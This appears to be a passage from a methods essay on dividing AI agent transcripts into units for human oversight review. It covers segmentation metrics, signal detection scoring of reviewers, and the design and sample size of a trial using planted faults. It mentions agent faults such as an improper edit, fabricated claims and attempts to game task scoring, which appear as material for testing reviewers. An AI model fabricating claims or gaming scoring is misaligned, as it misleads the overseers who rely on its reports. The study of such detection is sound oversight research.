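In the invented billing run, windows of 20 steps have 11 boundaries and match two of the four phase boundaries, so precision is 2/11, recall is 2/4 and F1 is 0.27. The boundary after step 160 counts as wrong, although the patching phase ends only two steps later. This scoring is harsh, because people also often put the same boundary in slightly different places. *Segmentation Similarity and Agreement* (2012) attributes these near misses to the difficulty of the task rather than to mistakes.

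One solution, used in *When F1 Fails* (Coen, 2025), is to count a boundary as correct if it falls within a set distance, or tolerance, of a human one. With a tolerance of two steps, the boundary after step 160 counts as correct and F1 rises to 0.40.

Two other measures give partial credit. Pk, which grew out of an error measure that Beeferman, Berger and Lafferty (1997), in *Text Segmentation Using Exponential Models*, proposed, compares pairs of steps that are *k* steps apart. Usually *k* is half the average length of the units that people marked. In a transcript of *N* steps:

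Pk = (pairs that share a unit in one division but not in the other) / (N − k)

Pevzner and Hearst (2002), in *A Critique and Improvement of an Evaluation Metric for Text Segmentation*, introduced WindowDiff, which counts the boundaries between the two steps instead:

WindowDiff = (pairs with a different number of boundaries between them) / (N − k)

Both measure error, so 0 is a perfect score. Suppose a transcript has 20 steps and people marked one boundary, after step 10. Then *k* is 5 and there are 15 pairs.

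| Method's boundaries | Exact F1 | F1 with a tolerance of one step | Pk | WindowDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After step 11 | 0 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| After steps 10 and 11 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| After step 15 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

A boundary that is one step late is entirely wrong under exact F1, correct under tolerant F1, and a small error under Pk and WindowDiff. Pk and WindowDiff differ on whether moving a boundary by one step is worse than adding an extra one beside it. Pevzner and Hearst considered the extra boundary worse and designed WindowDiff to penalize it more. For a reviewer, though, the late boundary may be worse, because it might separate an error trace from the agent's response to it, while the extra one only creates a one-step unit.

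The last two rows show that a method can score better by marking no boundaries than by marking one in the wrong place. *Evaluating Text Segmentation using Boundary Edit Distance* (Fournier, 2013) reports that both Pk and WindowDiff favor divisions with few or tightly clustered boundaries.

A fair comparison gives every method the same number of boundaries, because that number can affect the score more than the choice of method does. Coen found this effect on tolerant F1 when testing ways of dividing conversations by topic. In one set of chats, evenly spaced boundaries scored 0.633 when each chat had as many as people had marked. TextTiling, which looks for changes in vocabulary, scored 0.628 with 1.84 times that number.

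### Why matching people's boundaries may not help

In the billing run, a division that matches every human boundary still separates the note at step 52 from the improper edit at step 166. A division with one long unit from step 50 to step 170 would match none of those boundaries, but it would let a reviewer see both steps together.

*AgentPProf* tests both grouping and exact boundaries. When a model divided coding runs by task, its groups were similar to those people made, scoring 0.764 out of 1, compared with 0.541 for grouping by type of action. Its F1 score for exact boundaries was only 0.480, largely because it divided the work more finely than people did.

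In a separate test, an AI reader chose which groups of steps to open and then ranked steps by how likely they were to be faulty. Labeling the groups with task names instead of raw action names reduced the share of text it opened from 65% to 53%, but did not improve its ranking score (0.455 with task names, 0.465 with action names). This is only weak evidence about people, because the two tests used different runs and the reader was a model, but it is a good reason to test human review directly.

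### Scoring the reviewers

Researchers can score reviewers by their hit rate and false alarm rate. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes using signal detection theory to study how well people detect inaccurate or unfair outputs. The theory's measure of sensitivity, d′, uses both rates because neither is enough on its own.

| | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Hit rate minus false alarm rate | d′ |
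|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 60% | 5% | 55 points | 1.90 |
| Method B | 75% | 12% | 63 points | 1.85 |

Reviewers distinguish faulty runs from sound ones about equally well with either method, as measured by d′, but they flag runs more readily with method B. That is why method B has a higher hit rate and still scores higher after false alarms are subtracted. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, warn that subtracting one rate from the other doesn't separate sensitivity from willingness to report. A manager might still prefer method B if missed faults do serious harm, but could perhaps get the same result by telling reviewers using method A to flag more runs.

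The measure d′ becomes infinite if reviewers raise no false alarms, so researchers often add 0.5 to the number of false alarms and 1 to the number of sound runs, and correct the hit rate in the same way. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) applies this correction to people's guesses about whether they were talking to an AI. With no false alarms, the corrected false-alarm rate is 4.5% for 10 sound runs and 2.4% for 20. That difference alone changes d′ by about 0.3, so each method needs to be tested on the same number of sound runs.

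The other problem is that d′ is independent of reviewers' caution only under certain assumptions. The strength of evidence that reviewers perceive must be normally distributed for both faulty and sound runs, with the same spread. Researchers can't test this with yes-or-no verdicts, but Stanislaw and Todorov explain that graded ratings make it possible. If reviewers rated each run from 1 (certainly sound) to 6 (certainly faulty), researchers could calculate the hit rate and false alarm rate at five cut-offs.

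Reviewers should also state how confident they are in each verdict, as a percentage. If their confidence matches their accuracy, about 80% of the verdicts they give with 80% confidence will be correct. Researchers should check this match separately for runs that reviewers accept, because people using the Magentic-UI checklist became more confident in the wrong answers they accepted.

Time per fault found is the total review time divided by the number of real faults caught. Used alone, it can favor groups that stop early. A group that finds two obvious faults in two hours spends one hour per fault, while a group that finds eight of ten faults in 16 hours spends two hours per fault. A comparison should therefore also include the hit rate.

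### Why verdicts on units can't be compared

Suppose reviewers wrongly flag 2% of sound units, whatever the size of the units, and each error is independent of the others. The chance of at least one false alarm in a sound run of *n* units is:

1 − 0.98ⁿ

If reviewers wrongly flag 2% of sound units and their errors are independent, a sound run divided into 12 units has about a 21.5% chance of at least one false alarm. With 240 units, the chance is about 99%. The same 2% rate is therefore tolerable with 12 units but makes the review nearly useless with 240. To keep the chance at 21.5% with 240 units, reviewers would need a false alarm rate of about 0.1% per unit. Real errors probably aren't independent, because a suspicious reviewer may flag several units in one run and none in the next. That would lower both percentages but wouldn't make the unit scores comparable.

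Accuracy per unit is just as misleading. A reviewer who approves everything in the billing run would be wrong only about the unit containing step 166, so dividing the run into smaller units would raise the score. It's also unclear whether only one unit is faulty, since the evidence is in two of them.

To compare two ways of dividing a transcript fairly, reviewers should judge something that stays the same under both. For example, after reading the last unit, every reviewer could accept or reject the whole run and list its faults. This also prevents smaller units from gaining an advantage by giving reviewers more chances to flag something.

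Researchers need to score both the reviewer's verdict and the list of faults the reviewer reports, because a reviewer can reject a faulty run for the wrong reason. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) tested AI judges on research claims with planted faults. A judge with a calculator found more of the 484 faults than a judge without one (318 against 307), but gave fewer correct verdicts on the 447 sets of evidence (383 against 415).

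### A trial with planted faults

A fair trial would test every method on the same transcripts, containing faults whose location the researchers know. Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) provide a useful model in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*. They built 637 pairs of agent runs, each with one run containing an injected fault and a clean version of the same episode. The faults included fabricated claims and attempts to game the task's scoring. Their AI verifier caught 97% of the faults and flagged 2% of the clean runs. They tested only AI verifiers, but people could review pairs built the same way.

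Planted faults are a better standard than experts' opinions when experts disagree. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), three reviewers with PhD-level statistical training judged each of 40 analyses by AI agents, and they agreed little about major errors (0.30, where 1 is perfect). In *AgentCheck* (2026), which planted faults in agents' tasks, two people labelling failure detection agreed much more (a kappa of 0.75). The two papers used different questions and measures of agreement, so the gap is only suggestive.

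**Runs and faults.** The coding runs that Li and colleagues collected averaged between 20 and 44 steps, depending on the harness. Runs of about 40 steps would be practical, since a run as long as the billing run takes twenty hours to read. The faults should be of three kinds:

- Local faults, such as a command that deletes the wrong file, which a reviewer can recognize from one step.
- Faults whose evidence lies in two steps close together, which some methods will separate and others won't.
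- Faults whose evidence lies in two steps too far apart for any of the methods to keep together.

Researchers should choose the faults before anyone draws boundaries. They should also make the later steps consistent with each fault, since clumsy editing could create a peak in surprisal and unfairly help the surprise-based method.

To compare boundary positions, researchers would give each 40-step run three boundaries under every method, so its four units would average ten steps. The rule-based method would cut after steps 10, 20 and 30. The surprise-based method would cut at the three highest peaks that were far enough apart. For the human method, a separate group who didn't know about the fault would mark the run, and researchers would use the three boundaries that most of them chose. Units would still vary in length within a run, so researchers should report the longest as well as the average.

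A separate comparison would test unit size by keeping the method fixed and dividing each run into units of 5, 10 or 20 steps. With evenly spaced boundaries, each larger unit combines smaller ones, so the boundaries that remain don't move. If researchers changed the method and the size together, they couldn't tell which one had affected the results.

A group that reviews undivided runs would show what division costs. *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* (2026) used a suitable measure for AI reviewers of documents whose defects spanned sections, and found that they lost detection when the work was split:

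share of detection lost = 1 − (hit rate with divided work / hit rate with undivided work)

If reviewers caught 60% of the distant faults in undivided runs and 45% in divided ones, dividing the runs would have lowered their detection rate for these faults by a quarter.

Every reviewer would get the same time limit, such as two hours per run, and could finish early. Reading all 40 steps in full would take about three and a half hours, so reviewers would have to skim routine output, as they probably would at work. The software should record when they find each fault. Otherwise, if everyone used the full two hours, time per fault would depend only on the number of faults found, which the hit rate already measures.

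Each reviewer would use all three methods, on different runs, and would never see both versions of a pair. The three methods can be ordered in six ways, and equal numbers of reviewers should follow each order. Tiredness and practice would then affect every method about equally, unlike in the study of the Graphectory viewer, where everyone used the new viewer second. The order of unit sizes should be balanced in the same way. Researchers could then compare early runs with late ones at each size to see whether tiredness does more harm when units are small.

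Neither reviewers nor the people who match their lists to the planted faults should know which method drew the boundaries. Reviewers also shouldn't see automatic labels. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), one person checked 90 agent transcripts with the automatic labels visible and confirmed every label in a single step for 67 of them, which the paper says favors agreement. Reviewers should get the same instructions for both methods, because *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* reports that information given before a task affected how well people detected errors in an AI's output.

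### How many judgements would it take?

If the true hit rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the approximate number of judgements needed for each method is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists. The 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. For hit rates of 60% and 75%:

n = 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.1875) / 0.0225 ≈ 149

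Existing studies are much smaller. In the third Magentic-UI study, people judged 24 wrong answers with each display. By the same formula, a study of that size could reliably detect a rise from 54% only if the new rate was about 88% or higher.

All 149 judgements must be of faulty runs, because sound runs don't affect the hit rate. Measuring that difference separately for the three kinds of fault and three methods would take 149 × 3 × 3 = 1,341 judgements. Adding an equal number of sound runs would bring the total to 2,682, or up to 5,364 hours at two hours each. That is close to the 5,000 hours spent labelling *OSWorld-Pro*. A first trial could cut this by two-thirds by testing only the faults with evidence in nearby steps, where the position of a boundary should matter most.

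The formula also assumes that the judgements are independent, which they won't be if they share reviewers or transcripts. A careful reviewer tends to do well on every run, and an obvious fault is easy for everyone. If each reviewer gives *m* judgements with the same method and their results have a correlation of ρ, the required number grows by a factor of:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With six judgements per reviewer and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.5, so the 149 becomes about 224. Shared transcripts can raise the number further. Having each reviewer use all three methods recovers some of the loss, because a careful reviewer then improves the results of every method. Researchers could estimate these correlations in a small pilot and simulate the full trial before deciding how many people to recruit.

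Half of the runs in this trial would be faulty, far more than most reviewers see at work. People miss more faults when faults are rare, so the trial's hit rates would probably be higher than in everyday use, even if its ranking of the methods was right. Making only one run in ten faulty would be more realistic, but would require five times as many judgements for the same number of faulty runs.
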